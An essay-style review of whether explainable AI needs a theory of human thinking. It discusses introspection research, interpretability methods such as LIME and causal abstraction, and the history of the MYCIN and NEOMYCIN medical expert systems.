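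Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explainability methods, most of them academics. Eighteen had picked a method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, and ten because rigorous research supported it. Fifteen did not know how to check whether an explanation was good, and the same number had trouble explaining the results to end users. Only four had run a user study. Yet 26 of the 34 said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more willing to respond, and that earlier work found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

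One objection is that theory often follows working methods. Engineers built successful neural networks long before there was a theory of why they worked, and that theory is still incomplete. Explainability might develop in the same way, with researchers trying many methods and working out the principles from those that work.

Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that progress in neural networks was easy to see because better predictions raised scores on shared tests. Explainability has no such measure. The same method can pass one test of faithfulness and fail another, for example. Without agreement on what counts as better, researchers cannot tell which methods to keep.

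The reply is convincing as far as it goes, but it calls for a good measure, and people can often measure something before they have a theory of it. Forward simulation is one candidate measure, with the limits already mentioned. As foundations, Moshkovitz and colleagues ask for definitions, the properties a good explanation should have, ways to evaluate explanations, and clear uses for them. They suggest drawing on philosophy and psychology to define "explanation", but they do not ask for a theory of mind, and they say explicitly that work on new methods need not pause.

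The history of the agents in the coffee example fits the weaker claim. Harbers and colleagues had already used a set of fixed patterns to let such agents explain themselves. According to Winikoff, that work was not linked to the evidence on how people explain their own actions. Winikoff and others later noticed that the agents' beliefs and goals matched the terms people use, and replaced the patterns with a general procedure.

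## The view that no theory of human thinking is needed

Some people doubt that explainable AI needs even a simplifying theory of human thinking. They may argue that people learned to explain themselves long before psychology existed, so a machine could learn to do the same. Or they may argue that explainable AI needs a theory of the machine rather than of people.

### Learning to explain by practice

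On this view, people can explain their decisions without a scientific theory of thinking, so it would be odd to demand one from the builders of machines. A loan officer in 1850 could tell a customer why the bank had turned him down without having been taught a science of reasoning. Children learn to give reasons by hearing other people's and having their own challenged. A language model trains on far more explanations than any child hears, and its developers can train it further on the ones people accept.

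Practice seems to be enough to produce fluent explanations, since language models already write ones that people find convincing. It is less clear whether practice is enough to make explanations true, because it doesn't reliably do so in people. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) presents the classic psychological evidence for this.

In one of their experiments, passers-by took part in what looked like a consumer survey. They examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of the 52 participants mentioned position when the interviewer asked for their reasons, and nearly all said no when asked whether position might have influenced them.

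In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later answered questions such as "name a detergent". Some pairs hinted at an answer. Students who had learned "ocean-moon", for instance, were more likely to answer "Tide". On average, the hints doubled the frequency of the intended answers, from 10% to 20%. Students said they answered "Tide" because it was the best-known detergent or because their mother used it. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, though nearly all could still remember nearly all the pairs.

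Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked about their reasons work out what would plausibly cause such a choice, rather than observing their own thinking. If so, an outsider should be able to guess the reasons just as well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having participants read a long file on a woman applying for a job as a counsellor. They varied five details, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants rated her and said how much each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who had not read the file, guessed what effect such details would have.

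When participants rated the woman's intelligence, their reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the true effects of the details (1 would be perfect agreement), but the outsiders' guesses did just as well, at 0.98. When participants rated how much they liked her, the correlation between their reports and the true effects was −0.31, so the reports were no guide to the effects. In both cases, participants and outsiders largely agreed. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that even a correct report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. The test for privileged access in a machine likewise compares the accuracy of the machine's reports about itself with that of an outsider's guesses.

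These experiments do not show that people never know their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong, and they admitted that some participants may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Critics later objected to the statistics in the job-applicant study, and a reanalysis found evidence that participants had some access to their reasons. People may also report their reasons more accurately if they speak while still thinking. In *On the Opaque Nature of Intelligence and the Pursuit of Explainable AI* (2023), Thomson, van Stein and colleagues list many problems with such "think-aloud" reports but accept that they can be informative in fields such as complex mathematics.

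### Norvig's doubt about explainable AI

In 2017 Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google, used findings of this kind to question the value of explainable AI. Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'* reports a talk in Sydney in which he said that people decide first and, when asked, generate an explanation that may not be the true one. He thought machine learning might end up working the same way, with one system trained to give an answer and another to explain it.

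Norvig gave the example of a bank that refuses him a loan and tells him he didn't have enough collateral. That might be the real reason, or the lender might have disliked his skin colour, and he cannot tell which from the explanation. Someone who examined the lender's decisions over many cases could detect such a bias. Norvig still wanted explanations, but he wanted other checks as well.

Thomson and colleagues go further and ask what justifies trying to explain artificial intelligence when human intelligence is so opaque. One answer is that a machine is easier to test. A bank can give its model the same loan application a thousand times with one detail changed, whereas a loan officer would notice the repetition. Unreliable human explanations are also a poor reason to accept unreliable ones from machines, particularly when a machine may decide millions of cases.

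People constantly explain things without a theory of human thinking, so explaining does not require one. This supports the idea that machines can learn to explain by practice. But practice largely teaches people to give explanations that others accept, which may not be accurate. Norvig's second system would have the same problem, much like the explanation component that Jacovi and Goldberg criticised.

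*Artificial cognition* (Taylor and Taylor, 2020), which proposes applying experimental psychology to AI, calls such systems "introspective" because they share the weakness of human introspection. In one example, a network identifies a bird, and a second network generates the explanation that it is a Kentucky warbler because it is yellow. This explanation is plausible whether or not the first network used the colour. The second network is also a black box that would need explaining. Training it on true explanations would solve the problem, but people are a poor source of them because they cannot reliably explain their own decisions.

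Practice can sometimes produce true explanations. Nisbett and Wilson noted that clinical psychologists and stockbrokers could say, at least roughly, how much weight they gave to different pieces of evidence. They attributed this to training, which had taught these professionals explicit rules that they could recite. A language model given a bank's lending rules could recite them too, and its explanations would be true as long as it followed the rules.

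Nisbett and Wilson could tell that the shoppers' explanations left something out because the stockings were identical and the choices still depended on position. They weren't sure why position mattered, but an experiment was enough to expose the mistake without a theory of how people judge stockings. So explaining truthfully may take more than practice, but the other requirement could be a way of checking causes rather than a theory of thinking. Only experiments on language models can settle whether they report any of their own workings correctly.

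### Living up to a stated reason

The philosopher Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, objects to the claim that people are as opaque as machines. When people give a reason, they commit themselves to it. A recruiter who rejects a candidate for lack of experience, and the next day hires someone with even less, can expect colleagues to complain. Most people try to avoid such complaints by acting in line with the reasons they gave. An explanation that misstated why someone made a decision can therefore become a good predictor of that person's later decisions.

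Peters supports this with follow-ups to an experiment on "choice blindness". Participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most did not notice the switch and gave reasons for a choice they had never made. When they later chose again between the same two faces, they tended to pick the one they had defended. In a similar study of political opinions, researchers gave participants false feedback about their own answers. Many accepted it, and the change in their views lasted at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons.

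These results show that people stick to a choice they have defended, but not that the stated reason causes later choices, which is what Peters needs. For that, Peters relies mostly on the observation that people seldom accuse each other of acting against their stated reasons, and infers that people usually act in line with them. But such accusations may also be rare because few people check. A bank's customers don't see one another's applications, so a loan officer could give false reasons for years without anyone complaining.

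Peters contrasts this with a machine that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. Suppose it relies on ethnicity, and a separate program explains its predictions by age, which is correlated with ethnicity in the records. Age will often predict the machine's output correctly, but the explanation is false and will stay false until a programmer intervenes. A human who cited age might at least start to give it some weight. Peters worries that people will trust the machine's explanation because they assume from experience with other people that whoever gives a reason will try to stick to it.

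The contrast depends on one system making decisions and another explaining them, with no way for the explanations to affect later decisions. Peters thinks designers would have little reason to let them do so, because a complex system forced to obey a simple explanation would lose the accuracy that people use it for.

When a language model explains its own decisions, by contrast, the explanation becomes part of the text from which it produces its next answer. If it refuses one applicant and cites her short residence, that explanation can influence its decision on the next applicant in the same conversation. A bank that started a new conversation for each application would lose this effect, but it could store the stated reasons and supply them with later cases. Developers could also train a model to decide in line with the reasons it gives. To test for the effect, they could have the model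 judge the same batch of applications with and without its earlier explanation, and see whether it gave short residence more weight with the explanation.

If it did, the model would have become more predictable in the way Peters describes, but the original explanation would be no truer. If a bank refuses an applicant because of her postcode but tells her it was because of her short residence, it has given her a false reason, however consistently it treats later applicants. Postcode might also continue to affect decisions alongside length of residence. Peters accepts that a commitment cannot change what caused an earlier decision, whether a person or a machine made it. Self-regulation is a good reason to value explanations that people or machines keep to, but it does not remove the need to find out what the system computed.

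### A theory of the machine

In *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?*, Budding and Zednik (2024) give a qualified yes, but they mean cognitive models of the AI system. They start from the idea that people can trust a system only if they can both describe its behaviour and control it. For example, a bank needs to predict whether its credit model will treat women and men equally, and a carmaker whose vision software fails to recognise cyclists needs to know which part to change. Budding and Zednik argue that most existing methods help with only one of these tasks.

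They call a method "top-down" if it starts from the system's behaviour and builds a simpler model that reproduces it, as a psychologist might. Their main example is LIME, which fits a simple formula to a network's decisions on near-copies of an applicant. The boundary between approval and refusal may be a complicated curve, but a small enough piece of it is almost straight, so a linear formula can describe that piece.

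Suppose a network multiplies an applicant's income, in thousands of euros, by her years of residence, and approves her if the result is above 80. An applicant who earns €30,000 and has lived at her address for two years scores 60, so the network refuses her. LIME knows nothing about the multiplication. The formula it fits around her would come out close to this:

score ≈ 2 × income + 30 × years − 60

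The formula gives this applicant a score of 60, which is correct, and it remains accurate for people similar to her. It also provides a useful explanation by showing that another year of residence would help her about as much as another €15,000 of income. But for someone who earns €60,000 and has lived at the same address for six years, the formula gives 240, while the network gives 360. A formula fitted to that person would have quite different weights.

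The formula adds where the network multiplies, so an engineer who wanted to change how the network treats residence could search it for a part that multiplies years by 30 and never find one. This is what Budding and Zednik mean when they say that top-down methods can predict behaviour without supporting intervention. Other top-down methods try to imitate a system over its whole range, for example by training a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions) on its outputs. The tree may predict well everywhere and still be structured differently from the network.

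LIME has practical weaknesses too. Thomson and colleagues point out that its results depend on which altered copies it happens to generate and how much they differ from the original. Some copies may also describe impossible cases, such as a 20-year-old who has lived at one address for 25 years.

People can also misread the results. Taylor and Taylor used LIME on an image classifier's labels for a picture of a puppy "doing taxes" with a long paper receipt. For the label "toilet tissue", LIME highlighted the receipt but also much of the puppy's head. Taylor and Taylor expect most people to accept the receipt as the reason and ignore the head. In a picture of a pug in a blanket, LIME highlighted exactly the same area for "bath towel" as for "three-toed sloth". The explanation for "bath towel" looks much less reasonable after one sees the same explanation given for "three-toed sloth".

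"Bottom-up" methods start with the network's internal parts, as a neuroscientist might start with single brain cells. In feature optimisation, researchers pick one unit of an image network and generate pictures that activate it as strongly as possible. If the pictures are full of curves, the unit probably detects curves. Researchers have found units that respond to curves and groups of units that respond to dogs' heads.

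Bottom-up methods identify units in a network that an engineer can try switching off or turning up. But a unit that becomes active when a picture contains pointy ears might play no part in the answer "cat". Even if it does play a part, knowing about one unit is little help in predicting how the whole network will behave on the road or in a bank.

### Models that predict and can be tested inside

Budding and Zednik want explainable AI to combine the two approaches, as cognitive science does. A good cognitive model must reproduce the system's behaviour, and its parts must correspond to something inside the system that causes that behaviour. They see early examples in mechanistic interpretability and in a method called causal abstraction.

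In mechanistic interpretability, as they describe it, researchers divide an ability into simpler ones and look for the parts of the network responsible for each. For instance, language models can pick up a pattern from the text they are processing, which is called in-context learning. Researchers first studied this ability in the smallest network that had it. They found components, called induction heads, that find where the current word appeared earlier in the text and make whatever followed it more likely to come next. If a text has mentioned "Walid Saba" and "Walid" appears again, an induction head raises the probability of "Saba".

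The researchers then also found induction heads in larger models. When they disabled these heads, in-context learning became much worse. This is better evidence than a formula that merely fits the outputs, because the researchers predicted what a change inside the network would do and then made the change.

Causal abstraction starts with a hypothesis about the steps a network goes through. Budding and Zednik take an example from Geiger and colleagues, in which a network has learned to add three numbers. One hypothesis is that it adds the first two and then adds the third to the result. If so, some part of the network should hold the sum of the first two numbers. Researchers look for a part that seems to hold this sum, then intervene on it to test whether it does.

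Suppose researchers give the network 1, 2 and 3, and separately 4, 5 and 9. They suspect that one part of the network holds the sum of the first two numbers, so they copy that part's contents from the second run, which should be 4 + 5 = 9, into the first, replacing what should be 1 + 2 = 3. The network should now answer 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6 if the hypothesis is right, or 1 + 14 = 15 if that part really holds the sum of the last two numbers. The hypothesis is a faithful description only if the network's answers keep matching its predictions under such changes. It then explains the network in terms that anyone who can add will understand.

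Researchers could use the same kind of test on Saba's second agent, to find out whether it really was a lookup table.

Adding three numbers is much simpler than judging a loan application. Budding and Zednik admit that a function may be spread over so many layers that nobody can describe it simply, and that changing one part might damage others. For complicated behaviour, there may be too many possible hypotheses to test. The methods have not yet overcome these problems. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) says existing work partly explains fairly simple processes, though it also calls mechanistic interpretability indispensable.

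In a talk also called *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?*, Zednik makes the stronger claim that explainable AI needs cognitive models to promote values such as fairness. But Budding and Zednik borrow cognitive science's way of studying a complicated system, not its findings about people, and they write that there is "no need to assume" that artificial intelligence closely resembles human or animal intelligence. The claim therefore does not support the view that a theory of human thinking must come first.

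### Treating the machine as an experimental subject

Taylor and Taylor do the same with experimental psychology. Psychologists have spent about 150 years working out what happens in minds they cannot observe directly, by varying what people see and measuring what they do. Taylor and Taylor want researchers to study neural networks the same way, by proposing a cause for some behaviour, designing an experiment that could disprove it, and finding the conditions under which the behaviour stops. With a machine, researchers can then alter the network and see whether its behaviour changes as predicted.

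One example concerns networks that recognise objects. Researchers made pictures in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People mostly went by shape and answered "cat", while the networks tended to go by texture and answer "elephant". When the researchers retrained the networks on pictures with misleading textures, the networks relied more on shape. The preference for texture had therefore come from the training pictures, not from the networks' design.

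Another example is a steering system for self-driving cars made by the chip company Nvidia. Its developers suspected that it steered by certain outlines on the ground, such as the edges of the road. When they shifted only those parts of the image, the steering changed almost as much as when they shifted the whole image. When they shifted everything except those parts, the steering hardly changed. The experiment gave engineers a tested explanation of why the car turns, without requiring a study of how people drive.

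### Whether human psychology describes the wrong system

Taylor and Taylor argue that findings about human cognition should not be expected to apply to AI. They see no reason why a system should behave like a human mind unless it was modelled on one, and even then it might not. This suggests an objection to the idea that explainable AI must wait for a theory of human thinking. Even a comprehensive theory would explain how loan officers decide, not how a bank's network does. If the network decides differently, an explanation of its decisions derived from that theory would be false.

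Some machines behave in ways no theory of people would predict. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4, a language model from 2023, had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, although a person who can count to 30 can also count to 29. Researchers had predicted this kind of error from the model's training, because a system that learns to predict text should do better when the right answer is common in text. The number 30 is presumably more common than 29. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the example shows that a theory of the machine can explain behavior that a theory of human counting would get wrong.

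The objection is weaker for systems that resemble people. The key-finding robots of Nirenburg and McShane's group have goals and plans because their designers put them there. Language models learn from human writing and have picked up some human habits. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4's probability judgments broke the rules of probability in much the same pattern as people's do, and that language models, like people, more readily accept an argument as valid when its conclusion is believable. Taylor and Taylor describe an experiment in which even an image network showed a human-like preference for shape when it learned new objects. A psychologist's theory could suggest useful guesses about such systems, but researchers would still have to test each guess on the machine, and the test result, not the theory, would justify the explanation.

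Defenders of a prior theory can reply that a person must still be able to understand the explanation, and the networks' own variables may match no human concept. Suppose researchers found that a bank's model relied on a quantity that falls with income and length of residence and depends slightly on the time of day. They could state it precisely without helping the applicant understand the decision. If they called it "instability", she would understand, but the word would suggest things about her that the model never computed. Causal abstraction doesn't remove this difficulty, since people propose the hypotheses it tests, and they are likely to propose ones they can understand.

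The reply shows that explainable AI needs some knowledge of people as well as of machines, but not that this knowledge must be a theory of how people think. Biologists had to learn a great deal about bees before they could explain to the public how a honeybee's dance indicates the direction of flowers, but they needed no scientific account of their readers' minds. People can also learn new concepts. Doctors had no everyday word for troponin, but they now use the concept to explain decisions. A bank could try several descriptions of its model's strange quantity on applicants and keep the one that best helped them predict the model's decisions.

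The difficulty is greater if the applicant wants to know what the model believed or was trying to do. Researchers could still use causal abstraction, a method designed for systems that can be described at more than one level. They would have to say what a belief does, for instance that it changes with new evidence and combines with goals to produce actions. Then they would look for something in the network that does these things and changes the decision when they alter it. Everyday usage may not define belief precisely enough for this test, so a short psychological account of what beliefs do would help, even if it left most of human thinking unexplained.

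## A test from medical expert systems: MYCIN and NEOMYCIN

In the late 1970s William Clancey, a computer scientist at Stanford University, tried to teach medical students with MYCIN, a program that gave advice on infections and could explain that advice. The explanations helped students so little that he and his colleagues rebuilt the program as NEOMYCIN, a model of how a doctor diagnoses. The two programs are the closest thing to a direct historical test of whether a program needs a theory of human thinking to explain its reasoning, because they diagnosed some of the same patients by different kinds of reasoning.

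### How MYCIN answered questions

MYCIN contained several hundred rules that doctors had helped to write. Each rule gave a conclusion, the conditions for drawing it, and a number for how strongly those conditions supported it. The program worked backwards from conclusions to conditions. To identify the organism behind an infection, it looked for rules that could identify organisms and checked whether their conditions held, which often led it to further rules. When it could not work out a fact it needed, it prompted the doctor for it.

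The doctor could reply to any of MYCIN's questions by typing WHY. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) prints an exchange in which MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and MYCIN answers that it is trying to determine the category of the organism. It has already established that the organism is gram-negative (a result from a standard laboratory stain), is shaped like a rod, and can grow with or without oxygen. It then gives the rule it is applying, rule 37. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria, and weak evidence (0.1) that it is a different bacterium.

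When the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN goes up a step and prints Rule 3, which uses the category to identify the organism. The doctor can also go down a step by typing HOW. If the doctor asks how MYCIN determined that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, it cites Rule 27. For a fact the doctor entered, such as the organism being gram-negative, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question.

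MYCIN could do this because it recorded every goal it pursued and every rule it tried. Its explanations were faithful, since the rules it printed were the ones that had led to its questions and conclusions.

Scott and colleagues, who were among MYCIN's designers, wrote that such a system "need not be a psychological model" as long as it used much the same knowledge as an expert and reached much the same answers. If doctors understood the answer about Rule 37, as seems likely, then explainable AI does not logically require a theory of human thinking.

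### What the rules left out

Clancey's teaching program, GUIDON, used MYCIN's rules to discuss cases with students. Clancey (1986), in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, describes a session he found pivotal. A student suggested that the bacterium *Neisseria meningitidis* might be causing a 34-year-old patient's infection, and gave the patient's age as the reason. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for this.

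Yet the student had formed a reasonable suspicion from partial information. MYCIN had a rule that linked *Neisseria* to patients between 15 and 55, but it had not yet checked the rule's other conditions, so GUIDON found no conclusion to support the student. MYCIN would consider *Neisseria* only after establishing that the patient had meningitis (an infection of the lining of the brain) and that bacteria were the cause.

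GUIDON also could not identify which of a rule's conditions were evidence for its conclusion. *NEOMYCIN* (Clancey and Letsinger, 1981) illustrates this with a rule with five conditions. Under this rule, if the infection is meningitis, the meningitis is bacterial, only circumstantial evidence is available, the patient is at least 17, and the patient is an alcoholic, then there is some evidence that the bacterium diplococcus is the cause. MYCIN treated all five conditions alike, although they were included for different reasons.

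| Condition in MYCIN's rule | Unstated purpose | What NEOMYCIN uses instead |
|---|---|---|
| The infection is meningitis, and it is bacterial | To go from general diseases to specific ones | A classification of diseases and separate strategy rules |
| Only circumstantial evidence is available | To decide how much weight alcoholism should get | Rules for weighing evidence |
| The patient is at least 17 | To avoid asking whether a child is an alcoholic | A separate "screening" rule |
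| The patient is an alcoholic | To provide the actual evidence | A link from alcoholism to the disease, with its justification stored as text |

The order of the conditions matters because MYCIN checked them one by one. If the last two changed places, MYCIN would ask about a four-year-old's drinking before checking her age. But MYCIN contained no statement that children are rarely alcoholics, so it could not explain why it checked age first. It also lacked the fact that diplococcus is a bacterium.

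The condition about circumstantial evidence reflected a more general principle, that such evidence should count for less when a laboratory has seen organisms in a sample. In that case, a companion rule still counted alcoholism as evidence but gave it less weight. The people who wrote the rules had followed this principle in 40 pairs of rules without stating it anywhere.

The rule also omitted the reason for suspecting diplococcus in an alcoholic. Alcoholics tend to breathe in their own secretions, which carry bacteria from the mouth to the lungs. The bacteria can then travel through the blood to the lining of the brain. A student who hears this can understand the rule and remember it.

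Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* sorts the missing knowledge into strategy, structure and support. Strategy is the plan that determines what to consider next. Structure is the way findings and diseases are related, for example as causes or types of one another. Support is the reason a rule is correct. For example, one MYCIN rule advised against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The support for this rule is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. A doctor who knows this can also see when to break the rule, such as when a child could otherwise die from an infection.

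### Modelling a doctor

To find out how doctors choose their questions, Clancey's team gave cases to a physician, let him ask for information in any order, and asked him to explain his thinking as he went. *Acquiring, Representing, and Evaluating a Competence Model of Diagnostic Strategy* (Clancey, 1985) describes one of these sessions, about a 15-year-old girl who had had headache, nausea and vomiting for two weeks and had begun to see double the day before she came to hospital.

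The physician took the double vision as a sign of pressure in the brain, which made him think of a tumour or a collection of blood or pus. He also considered meningitis, but only a chronic form, because she had been ill for two weeks. He then asked whether one side of her body was weaker than the other. A tumour affects a particular place in the brain and chronic meningitis is more widespread, so the answer would help him choose between them. Later he asked about fever, exposure to tuberculosis, and travel to the San Joaquin Valley in California, where people can pick up a fungus that causes meningitis.

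The team turned such patterns into general strategy rules. One rule told the program to ask a distinguishing question when two diseases under consideration differed in some feature, such as their location or extent. By 1983 NEOMYCIN had 74 strategy rules, organised into 30 tasks such as "test a hypothesis". None of the rules mentioned medicine. The medical facts were in a separate part of the program, where the strategy rules could look them up.

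*Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) includes parts of a NEOMYCIN consultation about Mary, a 42-year-old with a headache, a stiff neck and nausea. NEOMYCIN keeps a working list of possible diseases, which doctors call a differential. Its trigger rules add a disease to the list as soon as certain findings appear. One rule adds meningitis when a patient has a stiff neck and a headache. MYCIN had no equivalent rule because it relied on its user to select patients who might have meningitis.

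A trigger rule usually starts the program in the middle of its classification of diseases, between broad categories such as infection and specific ones such as tuberculous meningitis. NEOMYCIN checks the broader category first. Meningitis is a kind of infection, so it asks whether Mary has a fever, and she does. It then works down through viral and chronic meningitis to tuberculosis, updating its list as the answers come in. When it runs out of questions about particular diseases, it asks some general ones in case it has missed something.

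One of these is whether Mary has been in hospital recently. If the user types WHY, NEOMYCIN replies that it is looking generally into her medical history to round out the diagnostic information, and that it still has general questions that could help. MYCIN could not have given this explanation. It asked questions only to check the conditions of a rule, so it always answered WHY by citing that rule. It had no general strategy rule to cite, and could not explain why it asked one question before another.

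NEOMYCIN produces its explanations much as MYCIN did, from a record of what it has done. To answer WHY, it finds the strategy rule that led to the question and fills in the details of the case. These explanations are faithful too, because they cite the rules that control the program.

### What Clancey measured

Clancey wrote in 1985 that he could not yet report formal, completed experiments, but that NEOMYCIN's conclusions were reasonably close to MYCIN's on ten cases from an earlier blind evaluation of MYCIN. NEOMYCIN's task was harder because it had to recognize possible meningitis from complaints such as a headache and choose which tests to request. In preliminary runs that Clancey and Letsinger reported in 1981, it asked fewer questions than MYCIN and got comparable results.

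His team also ran cases that began with similar symptoms but had different diagnoses, to check that the program would change its line of questioning. This tested whether NEOMYCIN could diagnose, but a program can reach the right diagnosis without reasoning like a doctor.

Clancey judged how closely NEOMYCIN's reasoning resembled a person's mostly by argument. In the girl's case, NEOMYCIN at first asked for more evidence of pressure in the brain, whereas the physician went on without it. Clancey considered three explanations: the physician might have been certain, known of nothing that could change his mind, or accepted the idea provisionally and planned to return to it if it became important. Clancey expected most researchers to favour the third, although NEOMYCIN's design was based on the second. He proposed to look for cases in which this assumption would make the program behave differently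 from a person.

There was less evidence about the explanations themselves. A prototype suggested that NEOMYCIN described its reasoning in terms close to the physician's. Clancey thought teaching would be the best way to evaluate the explanations, but he reported no comparison of what students learned from the two programs. He proposed a more demanding test, based on recordings of classes in which students diagnosed classmates who pretended to be ill. If the model was good, a program that used it might be able to predict when the teacher would interrupt and what he would say. To run this test, the team needed more recordings or a program that covered more diseases.

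NEOMYCIN could therefore answer questions that MYCIN could not, but it is far less clear how much the answers helped anyone. Hasling and colleagues found in trials that people needed to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate an explanation of strategy.

### Explicit or human-like

NEOMYCIN differed from MYCIN in two important ways. Its strategy was written in explicit rules that the program could look up and print, and it was modelled on a doctor's strategy. If only one of these changes improved the explanations, the case for a theory of human thinking depends on which one it was.

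MYCIN implicitly contained some human reasoning. Doctors had a sensible reason for considering a patient's age before alcoholism and a principle for weighing circumstantial evidence. Both affected what the program did, but it could not explain either. To explain human-like reasoning, a program needs an explicit statement of it.

The opposite case, a program with an explicit strategy that no doctor uses, is harder to find, but Clancey came close to describing one. MYCIN worked from infection to meningitis to bacterial meningitis to a particular bacterium, and he pointed out that this procedure could be written as a general rule applied to a classification of diseases. The program would behave as before, but it could then explain that it had checked for meningitis before checking whether the meningitis was bacterial because it always went from the general to the specific. Clancey thought this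 strategy could be useful to a student, although it was not a complete model of how physicians think.

CENTAUR, another medical program of the period, provides some evidence of this kind. Clancey classed it with MYCIN as a program that searched exhaustively from the top down. He credited its designer, Janice Aikins, with improving its explanations by separating the control of the search from the conclusions about disease. But like NEOMYCIN, CENTAUR also used trigger rules, so it does not isolate the effect of explicitness.

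A later change to NEOMYCIN is more informative because it made the program more explicit without adding anything obvious to its model of a doctor. Two of the program's basic operations, acquiring new information and applying rules, were still ordinary code. Hasling and colleagues rewrote them as tasks and strategy rules, and reported that the explanations became more accurate and conveyed the purpose of the program's actions more clearly. When they summarized what they had learned, they recommended making strategies explicit and abstract, and did not mention human-likeness.

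But an explicit strategy also has to be worth explaining. When MYCIN had to choose among several kinds of meningitis, it tried the relevant rules in the order in which people had entered them. An explanation that reported this would be faithful but useless. Hasling and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in NEOMYCIN. For instance, its explanation that it always asked the user for a certain kind of fact before trying to infer it told most users nothing useful.

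A human expert is a good source of strategies worth explaining. Clancey drew the stronger conclusion that building expert systems people can understand "requires a close study of the nature of expertise in people". For the same reason, he tried to avoid any numerical scoring in NEOMYCIN that people could not follow.

Clancey's account of how he built NEOMYCIN weakens this conclusion. The physician's remarks suggested many of the strategy rules, but Clancey relied mostly on the logic of sets, which the physician never mentioned, for his confidence that the central procedure was complete. The procedure gets the right disease onto a list of possible diagnoses, if only as part of a broad category, and then narrows the list. This part of NEOMYCIN is closer to a theory of the task, which is what McCarthy wanted, than to a theory of how people think.

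Human-likeness may also matter more in teaching than elsewhere. Clancey wrote that "we must teach a strategy that a human can follow", because students have to use it themselves. A doctor checking a program's advice, or an applicant asking why a bank refused her, only has to understand the reasoning. Besides, people can learn to follow a strategy that nobody has used before.

In one respect, imitating experts makes explanation harder. Experienced doctors go straight from a finding to a suspicion and skip the steps that would justify it. Clancey found that physicians often could not say why the rules they followed were correct, or could work out a reason only slowly and tentatively. NEOMYCIN copied these shortcuts, so its designers stored the missing steps separately, as text to use in explanations. The text about alcoholics breathing in their secretions, for example, explains why the rule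 is right, but the program did not use it in its reasoning.

Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, went further, arguing that a good explanation often has to reorganise the system's reasoning substantially and add information. If they are right, even a program that reasoned exactly like a doctor would need to do more than report its steps. But the more an explanation departs from those steps, the more someone needs to check that it is still faithful to the system's reasoning.

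Clancey came to doubt that "explicit" was as clear an idea as he had thought. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he asked what a program gains from a separate statement that children are rarely alcoholics, given that it does not understand what alcoholism is. One answer is that the program can print the statement at the right moment for a person who does understand alcoholism to use. He still thought the distinction between strategy, structure and support held up, but he regretted having treated explanation as a one-way transfer of knowledge from experts to users instead of something they work out together. He later joined the part of DARPA's programme responsible for presenting psychological models of explanation to AI researchers.

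On balance, the improvements in explanation that can be traced to a cause came mostly from making knowledge explicit. MYCIN's failures came from knowledge that its designers had used but not written down, and writing down more of it improved the explanations even within NEOMYCIN. Studying a doctor probably helped too, by providing a strategy worth writing down and familiar words for it, but nobody measured how much.

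### A theory of diagnosis

Even if human-likeness deserves more credit than this, NEOMYCIN's theory of human thinking was far from comprehensive. It was based mainly on one physician, an unusually good teacher, and it covered meningitis and the diseases that people might confuse with it. Clancey wrote that he was interested first in what people know about what they do, and only second in modelling how the mind works. Present-day agents built on cognitive models, such as the robots that searched for lost keys, cover more kinds of thinking but still leave out much of the mind.

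Clancey and Letsinger drew on about five years of earlier psychological research into how doctors solve problems, which had shown that doctors form hypotheses early and use them to choose questions. This supports the view that studying the relevant kind of thinking can help people build machines that explain themselves, but it does not support waiting for a theory of all thinking.

Someone who wants a broader theory could reply that NEOMYCIN managed with a small one only because its task was small. Clancey himself listed many omissions. The program could not reason properly about how a disease develops over time or handle a patient with several diseases at once. It did not weigh the urgency of a case or the cost of a test, and it could not get reliable information from a patient who did not know the medical terms. He admitted that what the model left out was more complicated than what it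 included.

A program for the whole of medicine would need to handle most of this and include it in its explanations. But a better theory of diagnosis would cover nearly everything on the list. Talking to patients is the only item that clearly requires a theory of something else, and a fairly limited theory of conversation might be enough.

A theory of one kind of thinking can also be useful outside its original field. Clancey's group taught NEOMYCIN's strategy to research assistants to help them debug computer programs better. The general question "Has the patient had surgery?" became "Has anyone edited the program since it last worked?"

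## Whether explanations learned without a theory are true

MYCIN's and NEOMYCIN's explanations were true because the programs printed the rules that controlled them. A language model has no such rules, and nobody gave it a theory of thinking. It learned to explain from text written by people, who often misreport their own reasons. Its explanations are usually fluent, and researchers have developed ways to check whether they are also faithful to how the model produced its answers.

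### Changing one thing at a time

In the standard test, researchers ask a model a question, change one detail of the question and ask again. If the answer changes, that detail caused the change, and a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention it. To rule out chance, researchers can set the model to give its most likely answer each time.

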